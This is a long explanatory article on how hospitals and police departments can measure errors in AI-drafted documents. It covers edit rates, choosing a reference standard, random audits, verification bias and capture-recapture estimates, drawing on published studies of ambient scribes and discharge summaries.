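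The amount of invented content is probably out of date. The tool used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not take in a whole stay's notes at once, so it summarized summaries and frequently got the order of events wrong. Newer models don't need that workaround. NYU Langone has also linked each fact in an AI draft to the clinical note it came from, so clinicians can check it quickly. If the links work, doctors will correct a larger share of the errors, which would raise the edit rate. Better drafts would lower it, so the hospital's drafts and review could both improve without changing its edit rate.

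### Lightly edited drafts that held up

Good results can also follow light editing. In *Editing with AI*, nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group answered 144 questions that patients commonly ask about cataract surgery. Three different surgeons answered each question, one writing from scratch, one editing an AI draft directly, and one telling the AI what to change. Two of their colleagues rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and risk of harm, without knowing how the surgeon had produced it.

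The surgeons who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%), but their colleagues rated the resulting answers better on all three measures than the answers written from scratch. The colleagues rated the answers written from scratch harmful 14 times and the answers from direct editing 7 times.

This is a comparison with hurried human writing, though, not a measure of how many answers contained an error. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, about one short sentence, while the directly edited ones averaged 335. A 90-character answer can hardly be complete, and the raters may have been able to tell from the length which answers came from an AI. No one rated the drafts before editing, so it is unclear what the 34 edits contributed.

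The timings suggest that the surgeons read the drafts they left alone. When editing directly, they spent an average of 27.9 seconds per answer overall and 50.2 seconds on the answers they changed, which works out to about 21 seconds for each answer they didn't change. A draft of around 350 characters is roughly 60 words, so 21 seconds is enough to read it once and think briefly. It is not enough to look anything up, but each of these surgeons performed at least ten cataract operations a week and would rarely have needed to. Twenty-one seconds would be much less useful to a police officer who has to compare a draft with a recording.

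One surgeon described leaving in advice that differed from their own. The draft said the patient could take a head bath after one week. The surgeon would have said two, but "edited only where there was strong disagreement" and let this pass because it was "not completely wrong".

The researchers treat this as automation bias, and another surgeon in the study worried that AI answers "can manipulate our thinking". But the surgeon read the sentence, noticed the difference and decided to leave it, so the review was not inattentive. It is also debatable whether the answer contains a retained error, because surgeons disagree about such timings. One said some colleagues would tell patients to come back the day after surgery and others a week later, while the hospital would want everyone to give the same answer.

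The editing software also affects the edit rate. On the same 144 questions, surgeons who gave the AI instructions changed 51 drafts, or 35.4%, compared with 23.6% for those who edited the text themselves. Their colleagues' ratings for accuracy and completeness did not differ significantly between the two methods, although they judged the answers edited by instruction less harmful. One surgeon disliked editing directly because it was hard to place a new sentence and match the draft's grammar, but found it much easier to add a point by instruction. People presumably make more small changes when editing is easy. Two hospitals with equally good drafts and equally careful doctors could therefore report quite different edit rates because editing is harder in one hospital's software.

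Reviewers can also check everything and change very little. The three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* changed about 8.3% of the text, close to the Davis median. They reviewed the reports on a page that set each section beside charts of the patient's data. They raised one minor concern, which they corrected, and no serious ones. Yet they reported no significant time savings compared with writing the reports by hand. The researchers attribute this to the physicians feeling obliged to verify each report in full because they remained responsible for it.

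That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from three physicians who knew they were in a study, and 14 of the 24 cases were urgent, which probably made them more careful. They also recorded their editing only in broad bands such as "less than 10%", so the similarity to the Davis figure is rough. Still, a manager who took 8.3% to mean that nobody was reading the drafts would apparently have been wrong about these three.

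### Frequent edits that brought no clear gain

Low edit rates are ambiguous, and the Davis data give some reason to doubt that high ones are reassuring, even though they show that somebody worked on the drafts. The ear, nose and throat specialists there edited far more heavily than the family doctors, yet they gave the maximum quality score to all 26 drafts they assessed in the survey. The family doctors gave some of their drafts less than half of the maximum.

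Only three specialists in that field took part, and the 21 notes with an edit figure may not be among the 26 they assessed. But if heavy editing meant bad drafts, one would expect the opposite pattern. The specialists may have been rewriting accurate notes to suit their own way of working.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* gives more direct evidence about what heavy editing achieves, because independent physicians rated the documents before and after the edits. In 60 scenarios, g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients by text, and experienced primary care physicians reviewed its drafts alongside the interview transcripts. The researchers told these overseeing physicians to act as though they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. The overseers also reviewed drafts by human clinicians, without knowing which drafts were g-AMIE's.

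On average, the overseers judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed edits likely to matter clinically. For g-AMIE's treatment plans, the figure was 50%. A hospital that saw edits at that rate would reasonably conclude that its physicians were paying attention.

The independent physicians found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. Editing g-AMIE's drafts improved the diagnoses in only 4 of 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13, while editing drafts by early-career physicians improved the diagnoses in 12 of 60. The independent physicians also judged that the overseers had not edited g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

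The quality of the drafts may explain some of this. In an automated comparison with the correct answers, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, against 53.3% for the early-career physicians. When more diagnoses are already right, editors have fewer chances to improve them and more chances to introduce errors. Another possible reason the researchers mention is regression towards the mean, the tendency for unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

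The ratings may also have missed some of what the edits achieved. The researchers read the edits and reported that the overseers consistently corrected made-up statements, while many other edits just shortened g-AMIE's long notes. Removing a false detail from a patient's history is worth doing even if the diagnosis stays the same. With only 60 scenarios, a modest improvement could also easily fail to reach statistical significance. The overseers had no specific training for the task, and the researchers think clinicians who knew the system better might do more with it.

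The study shows that physicians can edit often, believe that many of their changes matter clinically, and still produce documents that other physicians don't rate as clearly better. It does not show that the edits were worthless. Similarly, if police officers rewrote half of every draft, their department would know that they had worked on the reports, but not whether the reports had become more accurate.

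The two groups of physicians may also have applied different standards. The overseers sometimes edited for billing, for the next clinician's needs, or to help the patient understand the note. The independent physicians may have had a different reader in mind, so an edit that one group thought necessary could seem pointless or harmful to the other.

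## Choosing the standard by which a document is judged correct

Physicians can judge the same document by different standards, as may have happened in the g-AMIE study. An organisation that wants to estimate p, the share of its drafts with an error, therefore has to choose a reference standard first.

The easiest standard to apply is the signed document. Software can compare each draft with the version the professional signed and count every difference as an error in the draft. But this method treats every signed document as correct by definition, so it misses any error the reviewer missed. At Clinic B, 60% of drafts had an error and doctors corrected a quarter of those. Measured against the signed notes, only 15% of the drafts would appear to have errors, and none of the signed notes would. The method always gives an error rate (p) equal to the edit rate, a detection rate (d) of 100% and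 a residual error rate (R) of zero. If the doctors signed every draft without reading it, the measured error rate would be zero.

Signed notes were a poor guide to events even before AI drafted them. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters. Recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the signed notes listed as asked about. Observers in the room confirmed 53.2% of the documented examinations that could be checked by watching. The 38.5% is low partly because the researchers counted a stock statement that all other systems were negative as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, the figure is 54.2%. Unsupported entries were also rarer for examinations more relevant to the complaint. In patients with abdominal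 or genitourinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region were unsupported, compared with 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations.

Notes that clinicians write for research have the same weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. They found material differences in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these differences are probably harmless, since a concise note can properly leave things out. But anyone who used these notes as an answer key would penalise an accurate AI draft for disagreeing with them.

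### What a recording leaves out

A recording of the encounter doesn't depend on the reviewer, and an auditor can point to the words that support or contradict a statement. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked each sentence. They counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out.

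The microphone picks up only what people say, though. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, and 14 described drafts that lacked information nobody had spoken. One doctor discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. The note omitted the cancer, which was the reason those topics mattered. If nobody mentioned the cancer aloud, an auditor who had only the transcript would judge the draft complete.

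The same doctor felt a lump while examining a patient and said only that it needed further investigation. Afterwards the doctor added to the note that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. An auditor with only the transcript would have to treat that line, perhaps the most important in the note, as unsupported. Auditing against a transcript can therefore overrate the draft and underrate the signed note.

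Physical examinations cause the most trouble because doctors often do them in silence. Some of the Toronto doctors now describe their findings aloud for the microphone. Their notes will match the transcript better than those of a colleague who examines patients just as carefully without speaking.

Berdahl and colleagues avoided this problem by putting trained observers in the room. When two observers independently watched the same examination, their records agreed 96.8% of the time. But few organisations could afford this routinely, and doctors may object. The researchers had told the 12 participants that they were studying how doctors spend their time, and three withdrew their data when they learned the real purpose. Police departments have an easier option, because an auditor can often check the body-camera video to see what the officer did.

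### The patient record and the professional's memory

The patient's record contains much of what the conversation leaves out, such as the cancer diagnosis. It is also the natural standard for a discharge summary, because the draft comes from the record. But the record consists largely of signed documents. If a doctor once signed a note describing an examination that never took place, a later draft that repeats it will match the record and count as correct.

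The professional who was present knows things that appear in neither the recording nor the record, and asking them is quick. The Davis pilot and one at Stanford both relied on physicians' assessments of their own drafts. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, 11 physicians on a 24-bed hospital unit received a draft summary for each of their patients every morning for ten weeks in 2025, which they could use or ignore. In feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts could not have caused harm if left unedited.

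TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers as writing that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". This had to be true, because physicians found all 25 omissions by reviewing the drafts, and any omission they missed could not have been counted.

Some of the physicians were also poorly placed to notice an omission. April Liang, a hospital physician and one of the researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia. If the program had left it out, she might not have known anything was missing.

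The pilot also shows how much a verdict can depend on who gives it. One physician rated a draft likely to cause moderate harm because it did not mention that the patient had finished a nine-day course of antibiotics, or that the new tablets were preventive. Two independent investigators then judged that it posed no risk. The high rating triggered their review, so the review could only lower the number of drafts counted as harmful. A second opinion on the 88 drafts rated harmless could have raised that number.

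### Why omissions are the hardest errors to see

Omissions were the most common error in the Stanford feedback and the Davis survey, and also in simulations. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) tested two commercial programs on 11 scripted visits that people read aloud. The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, and omissions made up 83% of one program's errors and 54% of the other's.

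Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to spot. A doctor can catch a wrong dose by recognising that it is wrong, but to catch an omission they have to remember what happened in the visit and notice that the note leaves it out. That gets harder when a doctor reviews several visits at the end of the day. Five of the 17 Toronto doctors also said they remembered visits less well since a program began taking their notes.

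The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. In a separate experiment with planted errors that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. The explanation from memory is plausible, but it may not hold in every clinic.

The evidence is clearer for AI checkers. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with a single error, and asked AI models to score both against the transcript. Guessing would give the flawed copy the lower score half the time. The eight checker designs scored it lower 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

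Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript, which gave it something specific to look for in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Because both versions missed most omissions, an organisation that relies on an AI checker will tend to underestimate p, particularly if omissions are its most common error.

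Independent experts can avoid the author's blind spots and some of the software's, but they still need evidence to judge against. An expert who sees only the finished text can tell whether it is plausible but not whether it is true. Experts also disagree. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In another study, by a software vendor, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the software may have flagged trivial ones.

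### One set of notes, four review standards

*One note in three* mainly counts the errors in visit notes drafted by three commercial programs. In June and August 2026, Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations through the programs: 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. One program wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565. Nobody edited the notes, so the results describe the programs' drafts.

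An AI model compared each note with its transcript twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of eleven passes and for any other errors on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided the cases on which they disagreed. This process upheld 618 candidates. Several passes often found the same error, so the 618 represent perhaps 265 distinct errors. These errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6%).

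Many of the errors were ones a doctor would want to know about. Two of the programs recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The transcript is an adequate standard here, because no examination could have taken place. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one program recorded a definite aspirin allergy. When another patient's name was inaudible, another program recorded the brand name of a chemotherapy drug as the patient's name.

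The programs had no patient records, which would have supplied names and perhaps prevented some errors. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of flawed notes falls to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their method had contributed to the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the stricter of the two reviewing models, Claude Opus 5, judge the candidates again with only the instruction changed. The original, strict instruction was to refute a candidate if the model defensibly could, and when in doubt. The new, lenient one was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable.

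| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction reversed 902 verdicts, all from refuted to upheld. The share of flawed notes could therefore be 28% or 97%, depending on how much a reviewer will let pass. Replacing one strict model with another also nearly doubled the share, from 27.8% to 54.8%. Fox and colleagues treat none of these figures as the true rate, because they had no outside authority to decide between them.

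Two clinicians checked samples of the AI panel's verdicts. Fox, the lead author and a physician, judged 20 of 21 upheld errors genuine. A clinician with no other involvement in the study judged 12 of 12 genuine. Neither knew which candidate errors the panel had upheld. Both also saw candidates that the panel had rated important but refuted, and they judged all 13 genuine.

This is decent evidence that the 618 upheld errors are mostly real, and it suggests that the strict count is too low by an ordinary clinician's standard. But the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and people asked to confirm an error may tend to agree. The samples contained no deliberately baseless claims to test whether the clinicians would reject them.

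Fox works at Composo, which builds evaluation software, and the authors declare this as a competing interest. Their conclusion that buyers should ask how a vendor arrived at its error rate is convenient for such a company. However, they used none of their commercial products in the measurements and released their prompts and verdicts for others to rerun. They withheld the programs' names and the text of the notes, so outsiders cannot recheck the results for each program.

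Fox and colleagues searched every note in the census but knew only what the transcript contained. The Stanford pilot relied on physicians who could draw on what they knew of the patient but reported only what they happened to notice.

### Rules to settle before anyone starts checking

The results above suggest several rules that an organisation should write down before its judges see any documents. If it waits until it has seen its own results, it will be tempted to choose rules that produce a reassuring figure.

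The standard has to define what counts as an error. In the census, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the sampled complaints that text was under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. The standard also needs a rule for omissions, because the same fact can appear in more than one place in a note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that their panel had refused to count and found that in ten cases the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether its appearance elsewhere is good enough depends on where the next reader will look. A penicillin allergy that appears only in the patient's history may not help someone who checks the allergy list.

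An error rate per sentence also can't be used as p, which is a share of documents. Asgari and colleagues, who evaluated their own company's note-writing system, found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences, or 191 sentences in 450 notes. Those sentences could have been spread across as many as 42% of the notes or concentrated in far fewer.

Severity needs a written definition. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this definition, 84 of the 191 hallucinations were major. A written rule also makes judges more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details without a written rule, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. With a written rule, agreement was 0.66, although that test used a different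 pair of models and more items.

Judges also need to know whether a reasonable inference is acceptable. A clinician quoted in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* had asked a patient "could you hear any voices", and the program recorded that the patient denied auditory hallucinations. The clinician thought this a very good translation. Raters were stricter in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*. Callers had described a confused patient with cirrhosis, and the AI summary named a brain condition caused by liver disease, which they had not mentioned. The raters labelled such inferences hallucinations, though they did not report them as inaccurate. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, accepting clinically reasonable inferences cut the share of notes flagged from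 35.2% to 9.1%.

The organisation should not tell the judges how much each doctor edits. A judge who knows that a doctor hardly edits may search that doctor's notes harder and so find more errors. Berdahl and colleagues guarded against this kind of influence by keeping the recordings and observations from the people who extracted claims from the notes, and keeping the notes from the people who worked with the recordings and observations.

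Finally, the standard needs a rule for settling disagreements between reviewers. Biro's reviewers discussed theirs until they agreed, while Asgari and colleagues left the decision to a senior clinician. In the census, the choice of rule changes the error count. Both AI reviewers upheld 423 of the 5,898 candidates, and they split on another 812. Requiring both to agree would have given 423 errors, and counting every candidate that either upheld would have given 1,235. Fox and colleagues had a third model decide the split cases and published 618 errors.

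### What a draft error share means without its standard

Suppose a clinic edits 25% of its drafts, only to correct errors, and its drafts resemble the 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed twice. By the strict standard, 27.8% of the drafts have an error, so the doctors correct about 90% of the flawed drafts and 2.8% of signed notes still have an error. By the lenient standard, 96.5% of the same drafts have an error, so the same edits correct about 26% of the flawed drafts and 71.5% of signed notes still have an error.

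The standard also determines which edits count as corrections. A doctor who moves a sentence to the right heading has corrected an error under the lenient standard, but has probably made only a stylistic edit under the strict one.

Similar figures from different standards are also weak evidence that either is right. Davis physicians reported omissions in 18% of their drafts, based on their recollections of their own visits. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of theirs, using AI models that tried to refute each claim against a transcript. Either figure could easily have been different under another standard.

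Comparisons under one fixed standard are more dependable. If a hospital judges samples of its January and June drafts with the same evidence, rules and judges, it can learn whether the drafts improved by that standard, though not the true error share. It should still be cautious about small differences. When Fox and colleagues switched to the lenient instruction, the gap between the programs' shares of upheld candidates shrank from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and two of the three programs swapped places. The third had the lowest share under both instructions, but the researchers decline to rank the programs, partly because that one worked from transcripts while the other two used audio.

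Keeping the standard fixed takes some effort when the checker is an AI model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reached very different totals from the same strict instruction, so a hospital that replaces its checker between January and June may see a change that has nothing to do with its drafts. It can avoid this by keeping the January documents and having the new checker judge them too.

Comparing drafts with signed documents requires the same standard for both. If an auditor judged the 115 drafts by the strict standard and the signed versions by the lenient one, the share with an error would fall from 96.5% to 27.8%, even if every doctor had signed without reading.

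## Auditing signed documents independently

Once an organisation has set a standard, it can use an independent error audit to measure the share of drafts with an error (p) and the share of signed documents that still contain one (R), instead of guessing them from the edit rate.

The auditors need the draft as the program wrote it, the version the professional signed, and the source, such as the recording or the patient's record. Without the source, they can see what the reviewer changed but not which wording was right. They can find errors without the draft, but they can't tell whether the program or the reviewer introduced them.

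An organisation may have to change its settings to keep all of this. Draft One, for instance, saves original drafts only for departments that switch the feature on. Clinic recordings can be harder to keep. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, that some products keep the audio and transcript longer than others. They prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, so a clinic might pick its sample each evening from the notes signed that day and keep only those recordings until the auditors have finished.

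### Choosing which documents to check

The auditors should draw a random sample from a complete list of the documents signed in a given period. The list has to include documents that nobody edited, because any error in an unedited draft is also in the signed version.

A doctor who finds a draft hopeless may delete it and write the reply from scratch, so a sample of signed drafts can leave out the program's worst work. The audit still measures R fairly among the drafts that doctors used, but p will be too low as a measure of the program unless the organisation also saves and samples the discarded drafts.

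Reviewers should not know in advance which documents the auditors will pick, since most people read more carefully when they expect a check.

### Checking both versions against the source

It is safer for auditors to judge the draft and the signed version separately against the source, without knowing which one they have, than to compare the two side by side. A side-by-side comparison tends to make the review look better than it was, because the differences lead auditors to the errors the reviewer corrected, while the errors the reviewer missed look the same in both texts and are easy to overlook.

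Auditors also have to check the whole signed document, not only the places where the draft was wrong, because reviewers can add faults that a check of the draft's errors would miss. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched AI drafts, and the notes clinicians finalised from them, for 251 potentially stigmatising terms. About 21% of the draft sections contained at least one such term, and the share was higher after editing because clinicians introduced the terms more often than they removed them. The study counted words from a list, so some of the uses may have been harmless.

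Errors the reviewer added are worth recording, but in a separate column, because R covers only errors already in the draft. Mixing the two would make reviewers seem to have overlooked errors they created.

The auditors should count flawed documents as well as errors, because a few bad documents can account for a large share of the errors. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial programs, the average note had about one upheld finding, but more than half of the notes had none and one had 18.

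### A worked example

Suppose auditors check 400 pairs this way. They find an error that needed correcting in 48 drafts, and 20 of the signed versions still contain one.

- The draft error share, p, is 48 out of 400, or 12%.
- The share of signed documents with a retained error, R, is 20 out of 400, or 5%.
- The reviewers corrected 28 of the 48 flawed drafts, so the correction rate, d, is 58%.

The 95% interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6% for R and from about 9% to 16% for p. The interval for d is much wider, from about 44% to 71%, because it is based on only the 48 flawed drafts, not all 400. An organisation that mainly wants to know how well its reviewers catch errors therefore needs a larger sample than one that wants to know how many errors get through. Quadrupling the sample to 1,600 would roughly halve the width of each interval. If R were still 5%, its interval would run from about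 4.0% to 6.2%.

The intervals also assume that the documents are independent. If one doctor signed 100 of the 400 notes and missed most of the errors, the sample provides less information about the other doctors than 400 independent notes would. Fox and colleagues had a similar problem because several notes came from the same consultation, so they resampled whole consultations. That widened their interval only slightly, from 27.6–35.3% to 27.0–35.6%, but the effect could be much larger where a few people sign most of the documents.

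### Errors that are serious but rare

A safety committee may care less about the overall error rate than about the few errors that could injure someone. If auditors check 300 signed documents and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). In a hospital that signs 200,000 notes a year, a 1% rate would mean 2,000 notes with serious errors.

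If an audit of n documents finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 documents without a serious error, and few organisations will want to pay to audit that many.

Auditors can reduce their work by checking a larger share of the documents where serious errors are most likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1,000 of a clinic's 10,000 notes change a patient's medication. The auditors check 200 of those and find ten serious errors (5%), then check 200 of the other 9,000 and find two (1%). At those rates, about 50 notes in the first group and 90 in the second would have serious errors, or 1.4% of all notes. Dividing 12 by 400 without correcting for the sampling would give 3%, more than twice as high.

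Estimates of d are even less precise when errors are rare. Davis physicians reported a serious error in 5.3% of their drafts. At that rate, an audit of 400 pairs would include about 21 drafts with serious errors. If reviewers had corrected ten of them, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%.

### What audits before and after review have found

Few published audits follow the same documents from draft to signature. One of the most thorough predates today's drafting programs. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, randomly sampled 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it.

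A medical or pharmacy student created the standard by making a new transcript of each recording, replaying the audio at different speeds and consulting the medical record, for example when a drug order was partly inaudible. Two annotators then marked the errors in all three versions, and two physicians decided which were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

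| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software's transcription | 138 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 17 | 7.8% |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall in flawed notes from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to AI drafts. The fall supports that claim, but most of it came from transcriptionists, who cut the number of flawed notes from 138 to 32 (77%). Physicians then cut it to 17 (47%). A doctor who uses a modern drafting program usually gets the draft with no transcriptionist in between, so it would be a mistake to expect the doctor's review alone to achieve the whole reduction. The 47% is not a good forecast either, because it rests on only 32 notes and the errors left after the transcriptionists' review were probably harder to spot.

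Some physicians seem to have signed notes after barely reading them. Transcriptionists mark unintelligible words with a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still had such blanks, three of them in place of a clinically significant word. Other errors were much easier to miss. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, so the signed note appeared to call for a dose every four hours regardless of need.

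The physicians made stylistic changes to 71 of the 217 notes and added information to 59, but their review reduced the number of notes with a clinically significant error by only 15. The number of edited notes would therefore have been a poor measure of that reduction.

The students in Zhou and colleagues' study made their reference transcripts with the transcriptionist's version to hand, so they may have copied some of its mistakes, which would make the later versions look more accurate than they were. The audit tested whether the text matched what the physicians had dictated. The physicians still chose what to include in each note, a step at which a modern program can omit things.

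A more recent test did use AI drafts. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases at a hospital in Seoul. An hour later, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other emergency physicians then rated the notes written without AI, the drafts and the edited notes from 1 to 5. They saw the three versions in random order, labeled only A, B and C.

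The raters gave the unedited drafts slightly higher marks for correctness than the edited ones, 4.45 against 4.38, although editing made the notes more concise. The difference may not be real. Each draft appeared six times, once for each physician, so the raters could have recognised it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the difference in correctness was no longer statistically significant. The raters also agreed rather poorly about correctness, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

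We can't estimate p or R from average marks like these, because a mark of 4.4 doesn't show how many notes had an error. Song and colleagues therefore audited the 50 drafts separately and found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention when they edited the draft, but the least experienced one left it in.

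For omissions, the audit instead checked whether the physicians had included the missing items in the notes they wrote without AI. In 21 of 36 cases they had not, and Song and colleagues infer that the items were probably not critical to safety. That inference is reasonable, though physicians can share a habit of leaving out items that matter. The comparison also doesn't show whether the physicians restored any of the missing items when they edited the drafts. The audit therefore gives a rough correction rate for the single invention but none for omissions, which were six times as common.

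### When auditors see only the suspicious documents

Auditing a random sample is tedious because most of the documents turn out to be fine, but an audit limited to documents that somebody has edited or complained about will miss the errors in all the others. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. In the classic case, researchers judge a screening test's accuracy only from patients who tested positive, because only those patients went on to have the definitive test.

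Suppose reviewers in the worked example had edited 100 of the 400 drafts. They corrected 28 flawed drafts and changed the other 72 for style, but missed errors in four of those 72.

| | Edited (100) | Unedited (300) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Flawed drafts corrected | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Signed documents with a retained error | 4 | 16 | 20 |

An audit of only the edited documents would find that reviewers had corrected 28 of 32 flawed drafts, or 88%, when the true correction rate is 58%. If the organisation also assumed that the unedited documents were clean, it would estimate R at 1% when it is 5%. Four-fifths of the retained errors are in the unedited documents, which this audit would not examine.

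An audit prompted by complaints has a different bias. Nearly every document in it will have something wrong, so it can't show how common errors are, and it will miss errors that nobody noticed. Surveys of users have the same limitation. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians about programs that draft visit notes. Some physicians praised the notes as accurate and needing only minor editing, while others had notable concerns about accuracy. Such comments help identify the kinds of errors that occur. But a physician who never noticed an omission will not mention it, and may well be among those who called the notes accurate.

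Verification bias can also arise when software decides which documents people check. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran the AI model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 consecutive emergency radiology reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. The model flagged 207. Two senior radiologists examined the flagged reports and confirmed an error in 117, which the researchers report as an overall error rate of 14.6%.

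The radiologists did not examine the other 593 reports, so 14.6% is a minimum. On an earlier set of reports with deliberately planted errors, the model had caught 84.4% of them. If it did as well on these 800 reports, about 139 (17%) would have an error. Shen and colleagues warn against applying results from planted errors to routine work. If real errors are harder to find, the figure would be higher.

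Checking a random sample of the unflagged reports would have largely solved the problem. If the radiologists had checked 100 of the 593 and found five errors, they could have estimated about 30 in the whole group, for a total of around 147 errors and a rate of 18%. Software can save auditors a great deal of time by flagging reports, as long as they also check some of the ones it passed.

The 14.6% is also hard to apply to signed documents, because the paper calls the 800 reports "verified" in one place and "unverified" in another, so the figure could be the error rate before or after senior review. The model checked only the text of the reports, not the images. It could detect that a report described a fragment in the left little finger and then concluded that it was in the right one, but a report that named the wrong finger throughout would have passed. The paper also doesn't describe any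 AI drafting, so the result shows that reports in a busy emergency department can contain many errors, but not that AI introduced them.

### Estimating what both auditors missed

Auditors miss errors too. Zhou and colleagues had both annotators independently mark up the same 33 documents. Together they found 329 errors, but both annotators found only 171 of them. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words, but 32 involved clinical information.

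The overlap between two auditors' lists of errors provides an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one auditor finds 40 errors in a batch of documents and another, working separately, finds 30, with 24 in common. Together they have found 46 different errors. The second auditor caught 24 of the first's 40, or 60%. If she catches 60% of errors in general, her 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50 and both auditors missed four.

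If two auditors find a and b errors, with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the number that both missed as (a − c)(b − c)/c, which here is 16 × 6 / 24, or 4. If the 158 errors that only one of Zhou and colleagues' two annotators found were split evenly between them, the formula implies about 36 more that neither found.

This is the capture-recapture method, which comes from counting animals. A biologist marks the animals in a first catch, releases them, and sees what share of a second catch carries a mark. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) reports that Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and that Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the same estimate to a 1949 paper by Deming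 and Chandra Sekhar. Demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) recounts that the mathematician George Pólya later applied it to two proofreaders.

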